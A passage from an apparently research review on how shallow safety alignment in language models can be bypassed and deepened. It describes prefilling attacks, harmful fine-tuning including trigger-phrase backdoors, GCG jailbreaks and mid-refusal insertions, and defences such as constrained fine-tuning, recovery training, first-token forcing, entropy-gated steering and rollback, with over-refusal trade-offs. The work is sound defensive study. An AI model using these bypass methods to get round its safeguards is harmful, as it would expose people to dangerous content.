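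A single sentence could still change the outcome. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or an alternative plan. Those they had written themselves or taken from other responses had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. This is further evidence that experiments that insert text from elsewhere can underestimate the influence of a model's own words.

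They first made these insertions at the five most important positions in each response, but the pattern was similar at random positions. A well-fitting expression of doubt can apparently redirect the reasoning at many points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a few positions are decisive. Still, the model may rarely express such doubts unprompted, and most of its responses may be settled in a few places.

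Macar and colleagues found the clearest case of spread-out influence in a different experiment. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. From 40 questions where the hint worked, they took reasoning that ended with the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They copied the first sentence of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, and sampled 100 answers each time.

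The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the reasoning was copied. The rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have worked through many small choices about which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

This pattern was visible in individual responses, so it isn't an effect of averaging over jumps that occur at different places in different responses. A search for tokens with large effects would find none in such a response.

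## Training on the tokens that matter most

If a few tokens have most of the influence on whether a response is safe, developers can take two approaches. They can keep later training from changing the model's predictions for those tokens, which leaves its safety dependent on them. Or they can try to remove that dependence by training the model to stay safe even when it gets those tokens wrong.

### Limiting change at the first five tokens

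Companies often fine-tune an aligned model, or train it further for a particular job, and some developers let customers do this with their own data. A small amount of harmful data can undo the safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned version of Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of harmful responses to their test instructions rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six. The training signal was strongest and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

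They therefore designed a fine-tuning method that limits how much those tokens can change. The loss for a training example is

Loss = −Σ (2/β_t) ln σ(β_t ln r_t)

Here r_t is the probability of token t in the model being trained, divided by its probability in the original aligned model. The function σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β_t sets how tightly the method holds position t. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the probability of every token in the example. The new loss multiplies that push by

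w_t = 2/(1 + r_t^β_t)

At the start r_t is 1, so w_t is also 1 and the push has its usual strength. The push weakens as the token becomes more likely. Once a token is ten times as likely as it was in the aligned model, the push is at 2% of its usual strength if β_t is 2, and at 89% if β_t is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with this limit. The first three datasets are attacks, and the rest are harmless.

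| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B: ordinary → limited | Gemma-7B: ordinary → limited |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 → 4.6 | 81.6 → 1.9 |
| Examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant | 79.5 → 8.1 | 83.6 → 9.1 |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase (tested with the trigger) | 90.9 → 10.9 | 82.3 → 1.9 |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4 → 3.2 | 2.0 → 2.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4 → 3.2 | 2.8 → 2.4 |
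| School-level maths | 3.3 → 2.0 | 2.9 → 1.7 |

The limit reduced usefulness only slightly. On summaries and database queries, both models scored within two points of their results with ordinary fine-tuning. The largest loss was in maths, where Llama's accuracy rose from 25.5% to 37.4% with the limit and to 41.7% without it, so the limit removed about a quarter of the improvement.

These results are good evidence that safety in these two models depends heavily on the opening words. However, an attacker who supplies the first few words would probably get past the protection, because the limit barely restricted what the model learned from the later tokens of the harmful answers. The harmful-response rates don't test this, since they cover only responses that the model begins itself. The limit also works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning applies it, so it suits a company that fine-tunes models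 for customers but can't protect a model that anyone can download.

### Protecting a list of words

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, protect particular words wherever they occur in a response, instead of particular positions. Their method, called PACT, works as follows:

1. The aligned model answers a set of harmful requests. At every position in its answers, the researchers subtract the base model's probability for each token in the vocabulary from the aligned model's.
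2. They average these differences over all positions and answers, which gives each token v a score d(v). The 50 tokens with the highest scores become the "safety tokens".
3. During fine-tuning, they add a penalty to the ordinary loss at each position. The penalty is three times the KL divergence between the aligned model's probabilities for the 50 tokens, weighted by d(v), and those of the model being trained.
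4. They adjust the aligned model's probabilities before using them in the penalty, because a harmful training example can mislead the aligned model too. Once it has read the start of a harmful answer, it becomes less likely to refuse. PACT therefore mixes its predictions with those it makes when it sees only the response so far and not the request.

The ten highest-scoring tokens include "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also "or", "can" and "but". Alignment has made these words more common in refusals. A high score d(v) doesn't make a word pivotal, because it doesn't measure what happens after the word.

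To test whether the 50 tokens matter, Wang and colleagues changed their probabilities while the base version of Qwen2.5-7B wrote its responses. Adding 5 to the raw scores of all 50 at every step cut the rate of harmful responses from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to random tokens had almost no effect. But adding 5 multiplies a token's odds by about 148. A model pushed this hard towards "I" and "cannot" at every step might write refusals or nonsense, and a safety classifier could mark both as safe.

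Banning the 50 tokens is a better test of whether safety depends on them. The rate of harmful responses rose only to 41.5%, so most responses were still safe without these words. This suggests that even in the base model, other words can often keep a response safe. Wang and colleagues conclude that the aligned model depends strongly on its safety tokens, but this experiment used the base model.

PACT nonetheless works well. The researchers fine-tuned four aligned models on 4,500 ordinary examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. The table shows task accuracy and the percentage of harmful responses to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. "First-token limit" is Qi and colleagues' method.

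| Model and task | Accuracy: ordinary → PACT | Harmful: before fine-tuning | Harmful: ordinary | Harmful: first-token limit | Harmful: PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 81.7 → 80.9 | 7.0 | 94.5 | 80.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sentiment | 95.9 → 92.8 | 7.0 | 95.0 | 45.5 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 89.9 → 89.1 | 7.0 | 95.0 | 45.5 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 75.6 → 75.8 | 9.5 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 0.0 |
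| Llama-3.2-1B, maths | 46.4 → 44.2 | 16.0 | 77.0 | 34.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, maths | 75.7 → 79.8 | 0.0 | 86.0 | 42.5 | 14.5 |

PACT was much safer than ordinary fine-tuning in every case, and accuracy was at most about three points lower. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B still ended up less safe than before fine-tuning. None of these scores measures over-refusal, which is the most likely side effect of preserving a model's tendency to use words like "cannot".

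The first-token limit did far worse here than in the original tests. It left Qwen2.5-7B's maths accuracy at 56.0%, slightly below where it started. The newer experiments used more harmful data, different models and a different judge, so it is hard to say which difference was responsible. But they show that holding the first five tokens in place isn't always enough.

It is less clear that PACT works because it picks out a few important tokens. Wang and colleagues added its parts one at a time on the news task. Penalising changes to the whole vocabulary gave a harmful-response rate of 73.0% on HarmBench. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered the rate only to 69.0%, and weighting them by d(v) lowered it to 51.5%. By far the largest improvement, to 10.5%, came from mixing in the predictions made without the request, which gave the model a better example to follow. They didn't try that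 change with the whole vocabulary, where it might have worked about as well. Safety also stayed fairly stable when they raised the number of protected tokens from 50 to 1,600, so the exact list doesn't seem to matter much.

A list of safety tokens also depends on the text used to find it. *SafeSteer* (2026), which trains models on such a list, first chose the tokens from responses written by the original model. Most of them were formatting marks such as line breaks, and training on them badly damaged the model's safety. The method worked only when the responses came from a version of the model that had been steered towards refusing.

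### Teaching a model to turn back

The opposite approach makes a response's opening matter less. Qi and colleagues trained the aligned Llama-2-7B on responses that start with harmful content and then refuse. A typical example gives the first step for building a bomb, breaks off mid-sentence and continues with "I cannot fulfill your request". Ordinary safety training contains almost no examples like this, because people rarely write them.

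They used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and minimised

0.2 × E[−ln p(refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer)] + 0.8 × E[−ln p(usual answer | harmless request)]

In half of the cases, k was 0, which is the same as ordinary refusal training. In the other half, k was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model to keep answering harmless requests as it did before.

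After this training, supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer produced a harmful response 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. With 40 tokens supplied, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model also became more resistant to attacks that don't write any of the response. The success rate of GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. The success rate of a second attack, which samples responses under many settings, fell from 54.9% to 11.3%.

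Retraining again made the model only slightly less useful. A judge preferred the retrained model's answers to an older model's 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original model. But fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the retrained model's safety, so recovery training doesn't replace the protective methods.

A model that has learned to break off mid-sentence might also interrupt harmless answers. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) tracked over-refusal for a related method that gives some tokens more weight than others. As training went on, over-refusal fell, and so did the success of attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer. A model can therefore recover better from bad openings without refusing more harmless requests, though general abilities declined with longer training. The study also found that fine-tuning on examples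 of recovery changed a model's predictions fairly evenly across token positions, while DPO mainly changed predictions at the first few positions.

### Harm in the middle of a refusal

Qi and colleagues' recovery training assumes that the harmful text comes at the start of the response. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, tested what happens when it comes later. They cut off a refusal at a random point, inserted the opening of a harmful answer, and had the model continue. Inserting even 10 tokens often made the rest of the response harmful.

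They then trained models to recover from such insertions. For each training example, their method tries 32 random positions in a refusal and inserts 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each. It gives every position the score

score = (average log-probability of the harmful continuation) − (average log-probability of the likeliest refusal)

The "likeliest refusal" is whichever of four short phrases the model assigns the highest probability. The method picks the position with the highest score, where the model is most likely to continue with the harmful answer, and trains the model to return to the refusal from there. This resembles adversarial training in image recognition, in which a model is trained on the inputs most likely to make it err.

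The table shows the percentage of Llama-2-7B's responses that were harmful after three kinds of extra training, all using the same safety data as Qi and colleagues.

| Extra training | 25-token harmful opening | 100-token harmful opening | 25 tokens inserted in a refusal | 100 tokens inserted in a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
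| Recovery from worst insertions | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

The first row shows that a model learns little about recovery when it practises refusals that start at the first word. Young's analysis of the training signal predicted this for reinforcement learning, and here it also happened with supervised fine-tuning.

The second row shows that recovery training carries over only partly to harmful text in a new place. It may be weak against 100-token openings simply because Lyu and colleagues always trained on 50-token openings, while Qi and colleagues used lengths of up to 100. Even so, harmful continuations can remain among a model's likely responses after training meant to deepen its safety.

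Training on the worst insertions was by far the best defence against insertions. Against openings, it was about as good as ordinary recovery training for Llama-2-7B but worse for Gemma-2-9B, where 13.8% of responses to a 25-token opening were harmful, compared with 7.1% after ordinary recovery training. It also reduced GCG's success rate on HarmBench from 34.5% for the original model to 2.5%, though that comparison doesn't include the other kinds of extra training. Lyu and colleagues included harmless instructions to preserve usefulness, but their main results measure only safety, so they don't show how much usefulness was lost. The comparison also leaves out training on insertions at random positions, which would show whether searching for the worst one is worth the effort.

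The insertions also show that a refusal's opening only partly determines the rest of the response if someone else can add text later.

### Rewarding recovery at every position

Young derives a training objective that has the same aim. Ordinary training gives no signal at positions where the harm is already settled, so Young adds a penalty for failing to turn back:

λ × E[Harm] + μ × Σ γ^(t−1) × E[1 − P(recovery token at position t)] + KL(model‖base model)

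The first and last terms are those of ordinary training. Recovery tokens are words such as "I" and "Sorry" that suggest the model is starting to refuse. The expectation in the middle term is over harmful beginnings that the developer chooses. μ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ, which is at most 1, makes the penalty weaker at later positions.

Suppose that the harm is already settled and the base model writes a recovery token with probability p after a certain harmful beginning. Young shows that the best model multiplies the odds of a recovery token by a fixed factor:

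new odds = p/(1 − p) × exp(μ × γ^(t−1))

If p is 0.001, raising the probability to one half at the first position takes a μ of about 6.9. With γ at 1, the same μ gives one half at every position. With γ at 0.95, the probability at position 50 is less than 0.002, so the penalty has almost no effect there. An attacker who can supply 50 tokens would face nearly the same model as before. Keeping γ at 1 avoids this, but then the model must move further from the base model at every position, and Young expects it to lose some fluency or knowledge as a result. The analysis is mathematical, so it doesn't measure this loss.

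The trade-off may be milder than the formula suggests. Young's proof gives each harmful beginning the same weight in the penalty as in the KL term, but in the objective, harmful beginnings have very little weight in the KL term because an aligned model hardly ever writes them. Large changes after such beginnings should therefore add little to that term, which fits the small loss of usefulness that Qi and colleagues measured.

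A more practical problem is that a model can produce a recovery token without recovering. The word "I" can also continue a harmful answer, as in "I would start by", and a model could avoid the penalty by writing more sentences like that. Qi and colleagues avoid this problem by training on whole refusals. Young also points out that refusing halfway through can be worse than finishing an answer and adding context.

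### Suppressing the base model's preferences

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, look for places where safety training stopped too early. Their indicator is the base-favoured token, a token to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does at the same position. They argue that these tokens show where the base model's preferences remain.

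Their method finds the 100 most base-favoured tokens at each position of a harmful answer and adds a penalty equal to the sum of their squared raw scores, multiplied by a constant. At the same time, the model learns to imitate a "teacher" whose raw scores are

teacher = 1.2 × aligned − 0.2 × base

This exaggerates whatever alignment has changed. If alignment lowered a token's score from 5 to 3, the teacher's score is 2.6.

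The table shows the percentage of harmful responses when an attacker supplies the opening, along with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Harmful responses: before → after | MMLU: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0 → 0.5 | 45.0 → 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1 → 14.8 | 68.0 → 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9 → 44.3 | 71.8 → 71.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1 → 16.4 | 73.0 → 72.7 |

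The models became much safer and kept their general knowledge. They also lost less of their safety when the researchers later fine-tuned them on harmless data. But the usefulness tests were mostly multiple-choice questions, so they wouldn't detect a model that had started refusing harmless requests.

The gains are more convincing than the explanation for them. Probabilities at a position add up to 1, so if alignment makes some tokens more likely, it must make others less likely, and those become base-favoured. If safety training lowers the probability of "Sure", for example, "Sure" becomes base-favoured because the training worked. The indicator shows where the two models differ, which is nearly everywhere, and most of the tokens it finds are punctuation and formatting. Squaring the raw scores is also an odd way to suppress a token, since it pulls negative scores up towards zero as well as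 pulling positive ones down.

Imitating the exaggerated teacher could account for some of the improvement. Further training on harmful answers could also contribute, as the older recovery method suggests. On Llama-2-7B, the only model on which Bach and colleagues compared the two methods, recovery training reduced the success rate of supplied openings to 0.8%, and the new method reduced it to 0.5%. After fine-tuning on harmless data, both models gave harmful responses 4.4% of the time. Finding base-favoured tokens therefore seems to add little to recovery training.

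### Training on the first part of each response

Developers could also save effort by training only on the beginnings of responses. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses in which one was better than the other and kept only the beginning of each. They used the shortened pairs to train reward models, which score responses, and to train a chatbot with DPO.

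On one dataset, a reward model trained on full responses picked the better response in 75.9% of test pairs. Accuracy was 76.4% when training used only the first 40% of each response, and 69.9% when it used only the first quarter. On the test's safety questions, training on the first quarter instead of full responses lowered accuracy only slightly, from 82.2% to 80.3%. The safety drop was larger on two other datasets, from 74.2% to 67.6% and from 67.3% to 60.8%.

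The chatbot results were similar. Training on full responses raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against a standard opponent from 21.5% to 24.9%, and training on only the first halves raised it to 25.2%. Training on only the first quarters lowered it slightly, to 21.1%, so the first quarter of a response doesn't contain everything the model needs to learn.

These experiments support only a weak version of the claim that a few tokens matter. A quarter of a 300-token response is 75 tokens, and any one of them could be important. Training on the last halves of responses would show whether the beginning is special or any large piece would do. The researchers warn that training on shortened responses is a form of shallow alignment, which may improve test scores while moving a model further from what people want. The safety risk is that this training leaves out any wrong dose or dangerous detail in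 the second half of an answer.

### Single-token training for safety

Training on single tokens with Pivotal Token Search or Cliff-DPO has improved accuracy in mathematics. The closest methods for safety still train on whole responses but give some tokens more weight. In *TLRS-DPO*, Ji and Wan (2026) calculate a risk score for each token of a rejected response from how its probability has changed during training, and penalise only the high-risk tokens. They report safer behaviour than with standard DPO and little loss of helpfulness. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) applies a similar idea to a version of Llama-3.1-8B without safeguards, using a separate monitoring model to score how harmful each token is. In *ConfPO*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) select tokens by the model's own confidence and get better results than standard DPO on general tests of chatbot quality, which don't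 measure safety.

None of these methods selects tokens by their measured effect on the outcome. A risk score may pick out the name of a dangerous chemical instead of the earlier, innocent-looking token that made a harmful response likely.

Copying the mathematical method could also make safety shallower. If a developer searched an aligned model's ordinary responses for tokens that change the safety probability, many of the pairs would probably contrast a refusal opening such as "I" with "Sure". Training on those pairs would strengthen the model's preference for the refusal opening but wouldn't teach it to recover later in a response.

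It would be better to search for pivotal tokens in responses where a harmful answer has already begun. After being given five harmful tokens, the original Llama-2-7B gave a harmful response 42% of the time. If the odds are similarly close to even for many individual requests, a search could find the tokens where the model either continues the harmful answer or turns away from it. Comparing a model trained on those tokens with one trained on an equal number of random tokens from the same responses would show whether finding the pivotal ones makes a model safer.

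## Intervening while the response is being written

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and alter its response during generation. Every such method needs a gate, which is a rule for choosing where to intervene. Researchers have tried intervening at the first word, where the model is uncertain, where it is confident, or after a check finds harmful text. If a few tokens determine whether a response is safe, a gate that selects them should work better than one that selects positions at random, and intervening only at those tokens should be enough to make the response safe.

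### Forcing the first word

The simplest gate opens once, at the first token. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, describe a method of this kind called D-STT:

1. An aligned model answers 36 harmful requests twice each, and GPT-4 checks that all 72 responses are refusals.
2. The researchers count how often each token comes first in these refusals.
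3. For every later prompt, harmful or not, the software draws the first token according to those frequencies. The model writes the rest as usual.

In practice, nearly every response then begins with "I". All 72 refusals from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B began that way, as did 87.5% of those from Llama-2-7B. Every refusal that Gu and colleagues collected from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also began with "I". The method doesn't need to detect harmful requests, because "I" can begin a helpful answer ("I'm glad you asked!") as well as a refusal.

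Gu and colleagues tested D-STT against eight kinds of jailbreak, counting an attack as successful if the response contained no stock refusal phrase. With D-STT, the average success rate fell from 78.5% to 8.0% for Vicuna-7B, from 50.8% to 15.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 11.0% to 1.0% for Llama-2-7B. GPT-4's ratings of harmfulness also fell, with Vicuna's average dropping from 3.9 to 1.2 on a five-point scale.

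The table shows percentages without and with D-STT. The ReNeLLM attack hides a request inside a story or a piece of code for the model to complete.

| Model | ReNeLLM attacks that succeed | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Coding tasks passed | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100 → 46 | 34.0 → 36.0 | 16.5 → 14.6 | 16.5 → 15.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 → 0 | 41.2 → 42.4 | 14.0 → 12.2 | 20.0 → 20.0 |
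| Qwen2.5-7B | 96 → 38 | 2.0 → 4.0 | 72.0 → 63.4 | 87.5 → 87.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78 → 40 | 12.0 → 20.8 | 58.5 → 51.8 | 75.0 → 75.0 |

This is a large gain in safety for a change to one token, and the side effects are modest. But Gu and colleagues call the loss on coding and maths "extremely marginal", which doesn't fit the 8.5-point drop in Qwen's coding score. Gemma also refused many more harmless prompts.

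Part of D-STT's benefit comes from blocking the model's usual opening. Gu and colleagues repeated one attack on Vicuna with "Hi" as the forced first word, because "Hi" can precede either a refusal or an answer. The attack succeeded 88% of the time with no defence, 46% with "Hi" and 6% with D-STT, so about half of the improvement didn't depend on using a word typical of refusals. On Llama-2, "Hi" left the success rate at 18%, while D-STT reduced it to zero.

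Gu and colleagues conclude that the trigger token activates a safety mechanism inside the model. A simpler explanation follows from Bayes' rule. "I" is more common at the start of refusals than of harmful answers, so starting a response with "I" makes a refusal more likely.

On Llama-2, forcing four tokens instead of one improved the harmfulness score by only about 3%. The average quality of answers to ordinary questions fell by 1.5% with one forced token, 11.1% with two and 23.5% with four. We would expect quality to fall as more tokens are forced, because a helpful answer can easily follow "I" but not "I cannot fulfill".

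The first word doesn't always determine whether a response is safe. In one failure, Vicuna began "I have enhanced the code" and went on to outline an attack on a website. Conversely, when Gu and colleagues optimised prompts to make responses continue "I am happy to help", one Llama-2 response began "I'm happy to help!" but then refused. None of these attacks succeeded on any of the four models, but the researchers had optimised them only on Llama-2, so this is a weak test of the other three.

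D-STT shows that the first word can influence whether a response is safe under attack, but not how much that word varies naturally. The method can't help when an attacker supplies the opening of the response. In reasoning models, the outcome is often settled before the answer begins, so forcing the answer's first word may come too late.

### Steering where the model is uncertain

Instead of dictating a token, a developer can adjust the probabilities of the tokens the model is considering. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, do this only at positions with high entropy. Their method is called Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA). Where the gate is open, the new probability of a token v is

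p_new(v) = p(v) × exp(β × R(prefix + v)) / Z

Here R is the predicted reward of the finished response if the model writes v next, β sets the strength of the steering, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the gate is closed, the model uses its ordinary probabilities. To save computation, the software calculates R for only the ten most likely tokens.

This formula resembles the optimal solution in Young's analysis of training, applied one token at a time. It also has a direct link to the safety probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability of v among responses that end safely is

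P(v | safe) = p(v) × V_t / V_(t−1)

where V_t is the safety probability after v. If exp(β × R) equalled V_t, steering at every position would make the model write only responses that end safely, in the same proportions as before. In the earlier example, steering the first word would reduce the probability of "Sure" from 0.10 to 0.017. This alone would cut the share of unsafe replies from 10.3% to 3.4%, and later steering would have to remove the rest.

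The formula changes nothing at positions where every candidate leads to the same safety probability. With an accurate value model, a developer could therefore skip these positions without affecting the response. This is the best argument for sparse steering, but we would still need to know whether entropy identifies the positions to skip.

The value model, which predicts R, is itself a language model with an extra output. Hu and colleagues trained it on about 117,000 responses that another model had scored. A common approach compares the prediction after every token with the score of the finished response, r:

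Loss = (1/T) Σ (R_t − r)²

Hu and colleagues instead compare r with the average prediction over all T tokens:

Loss = ((1/T) Σ R_t − r)²

They argue that the common loss should not push every prediction towards the same score. In theory, though, the common loss is better founded than the new one. The prediction that minimises a squared error over many responses is the average score of responses sharing that prefix, which is what R should be. The new loss can be zero even if every individual prediction is wrong, as long as the errors cancel.

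The new loss worked better in practice. When Hu and colleagues steered every token of Qwen3-1.7B's responses to harmful requests, the average reward was 16.3 with the new loss and 13.0 with the old one. The new value model was also better at detecting nonsense, such as "Banana elephant purple", in the middle of a response. But detecting a bad phrase is easier than recognising a harmless-looking token that makes a bad ending likely.

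### Which gate works best

Hu and colleagues then compared four kinds of gate on two small base models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 general instructions:

- A random gate opens at each position with a fixed probability.
- A positional gate opens for the first tokens of a response, up to a chosen number.
- An attention gate opens when the model draws on text from further back, which may mark the start of a new idea.
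- An entropy gate opens when the entropy exceeds a threshold.

They varied how often each gate opened and scored the responses with a reward model not used in training. The entropy gate did best on both harmful requests and general instructions, and the random gate did poorly. The positional gate was competitive on harmful requests when it steered few tokens, but it soon stopped improving as it steered more, and it did worse on general instructions. The attention gate gave less consistent gains.

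These results fit what we know about refusals. On harmful requests, the entropy gate mostly selected positions early in the response, so its selections partly overlapped with the other gate's. On general instructions, it selected positions more evenly across the response.

The random gate is a valuable control but an easy one to beat, because much of its steering falls on positions where steering almost never changes the token. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.999, raising the odds of the alternatives by a factor of 2.7 still leaves that token at about 0.997. A harder test would choose at random among positions where several tokens are plausible. That would show whether the highest-entropy positions are special or whether the entropy gate mainly avoids positions where steering has almost no effect.

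### How many tokens need steering

Across most models and tasks, Hu and colleagues got the best results by steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. They capped responses at 256 tokens, so the longest ones had 51 to 205 steered tokens, which is hard to call a small number. Safety required steering a larger share of tokens than helpfulness or honesty did. The best entropy threshold was about 1.0 nats for all three, but harmful prompts produced higher entropy, so more positions exceeded it.

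Like the results from training on the most uncertain 20% of tokens, these results don't show whether a few pivotal tokens produced most of the effect. Closing the gate at some of the selected positions and measuring how much of the effect is lost would help settle this.

Sparse steering clearly saves computation. Steering about 20% of tokens gave results similar to generating eight complete responses and keeping the best, with roughly a quarter of the computation. It is less clear that sparse steering is safer than steering every token. On harmful requests, GPT-4o rated Qwen3-1.7B's responses 3.3 out of 10 without steering, 8.1 with steering at every token and 8.2 with sparse steering. The reward model gave slightly higher scores to steering every token in all three models for which Hu and colleagues made this comparison. On general instructions, sparse steering had a small advantage in most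 of these comparisons.

Both scores mix safety with qualities such as relevance and detail, so they don't measure how many responses were harmful. The largest gains also came from base models. In an aligned model, a threshold of 1.0 nats would miss any two-way choice between "I" and "Sure", and so would Akgül and colleagues' threshold. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens may have large effects.

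### Interrupting where the model is confident

Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, use the opposite gate. Their method, SafeRemind, interrupts a reasoning model when its entropy is low:

1. The model writes its reasoning as usual.
2. At the end of each paragraph, the software calculates the entropy of the next token.
3. If the entropy is below 0.5 and the software hasn't yet interrupted this response, it adds a safety reminder to the reasoning.
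4. The model continues from the reminder and then writes its answer.

The reminder is about 70 words long. It begins "Wait, is this request potentially harmful?" and lists 14 kinds of content the model must not provide. It ends with a warning that a disclaimer may not be enough.

SafeRemind raised DeepSeek-R1 7B's share of safe answers from 53% to 90% on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, and from 45% to 90.5% on HarmBench. A 32-billion-parameter version improved from 71% to 98% on JailbreakBench. The 7B model's accuracy on maths problems fell only from 88.4% to 86.2%, but it refused 19.2% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 4.4%.

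The safety figures may be somewhat too high, because the list of harms in the reminder closely follows the 14 categories used by Llama Guard 3, the classifier that judged the answers. The method might do less well on harms outside that list.

The idea for the gate came from an analysis of DeepSeek-R1 7B's reasoning on the same 100 requests, 87 of which gave usable responses. GPT-4.1 labelled each paragraph as neutral, refusing, developing harmful content, or questioning whether the request was safe. Responses that ended safely averaged 1.4 questioning paragraphs, compared with 0.6 for unsafe ones. Entropy averaged 1.296 just before a questioning paragraph and 1.473 just before the others (p = 0.032).

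Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a "decision-locking point", where the model has committed to a line of reasoning and needs a chance to reconsider. The evidence for this is weak because the difference is small and the statistical test treats paragraphs as independent, although many came from the same response. Both averages are also more than twice the 0.5 threshold, so SafeRemind wouldn't act at the point where a typical self-question begins.

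Low entropy before a question may also mean only that its first word is easy to predict, since many such paragraphs could open with "Wait". Only resampling from these points would show whether the outcome is already fixed at them. Kim and colleagues elsewhere describe the same entropy signal as a sign of "latent internal conflict", which is nearly the opposite of commitment.

### How opposite gates can both work

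SIA and SafeRemind intervene in different ways, so their gates needn't conflict. SIA chooses among tokens that the model might write, so it has to act before the choice and can do little when only one token is likely. SafeRemind writes its own text, so it can interrupt after the model has committed to an approach.

Alternatively, a safety reminder may help wherever it is placed. Kim and colleagues' own results fit this explanation better. They tried gates that opened when entropy was below various thresholds and gates that opened when it was above them, with at most one reminder per response. Without a reminder, 53.0% of answers to harmful requests were safe, and the model refused 4.4% of harmless prompts.

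| Entropy threshold | Safe answers, gate opens below | Harmless prompts refused, gate opens below | Safe answers, gate opens above | Harmless prompts refused, gate opens above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 19.2% | 90.0% | 24.4% |
| 1.0 | 94.0% | 27.2% | 86.0% | 18.4% |
| 1.5 | 95.0% | 27.6% | 73.0% | 8.8% |
| 2.0 | 96.0% | 28.0% | 57.0% | 4.4% |

Reversing the gate at 0.5 made no difference to safety. The model refused 13 more of the 250 harmless prompts, which could be due to chance. Inserting the reminder only when entropy was above 1.0 gave 86.0% safe answers and 18.4% over-refusal, almost the same balance as SafeRemind's chosen setting. With only 100 harmful requests, a four-point difference in safety could easily be due to chance.

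Kim and colleagues note that gates opening at low entropy were generally safer. But a gate that opens below 2.0 will open in nearly every response, while one that opens only above 2.0 may never open. Safety and over-refusal rise and fall together in the table, as they would if the main factor were how often the model received a reminder.

Changing the wording of the reminder had a much larger effect than reversing the gate. With the fixed text, 90% of answers were safe, compared with 68% when the model wrote its own safety question for each request. The fixed text contains both a question and instructions on what to refuse.

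Adding the reminder to the reasoning every time made all 100 answers safe, but the model refused 31.6% of harmless prompts and its maths accuracy fell to 79.6%. The gate therefore reduces this loss of usefulness, though it might do so either by adding the reminder at good moments or only by adding it less often.

Researchers could tell these apart by inserting the same reminder at randomly chosen paragraph breaks, as often and as far into the reasoning as SafeRemind does. If SafeRemind still gave a better balance of safety and over-refusal, the entropy signal would explain the difference. Kim and colleagues tested the reversed gate but did not run this control.

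### Going back after a check finds harm

Software can also wait until harmful text appears, delete it and have the model generate a replacement. In a rollback method called progressive self-reflection (PSR), the model writes 32 tokens of reasoning, and the software then prompts the same model to classify the text so far as harmful or not. If it is classified as harmful, the software discards those 32 tokens and samples new ones; otherwise generation continues.

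Rollback can be used without a theory of where pivotal tokens occur, but its success depends on how far back it goes. Suppose a reply begins with "Sure", after which 85% of continuations are harmful, and the check detects the harm 40 tokens later. If the software goes back 32 tokens, "Sure" remains in place. If each new attempt then has the same 85% chance of being harmful, there is a 44% chance that five attempts will all be harmful. If the software goes back to the beginning instead, the first new attempt has a 10.3% chance of being harmful.

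A longer rollback discards more good text and makes the user wait longer. Ideally, a method would roll back to just before the last token that sharply lowered the probability of a safe response. A value model that scores each token could help find that token, though running one at every position adds computation.

The check can also wrongly flag a harmless response, such as a careful answer about medicines. The software then keeps resampling until the text passes the check, and a refusal is the kind of text most likely to pass. Rollback can therefore cause over-refusal even though it inserts no text.

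### What these defences do to over-refusal

Ri and colleagues tested three methods on the four reasoning models from their study of early decisions. SafePath starts the reasoning with the words "Let's think about safety first," SafeRemind intervenes when entropy drops, and PSR intervenes after a check.

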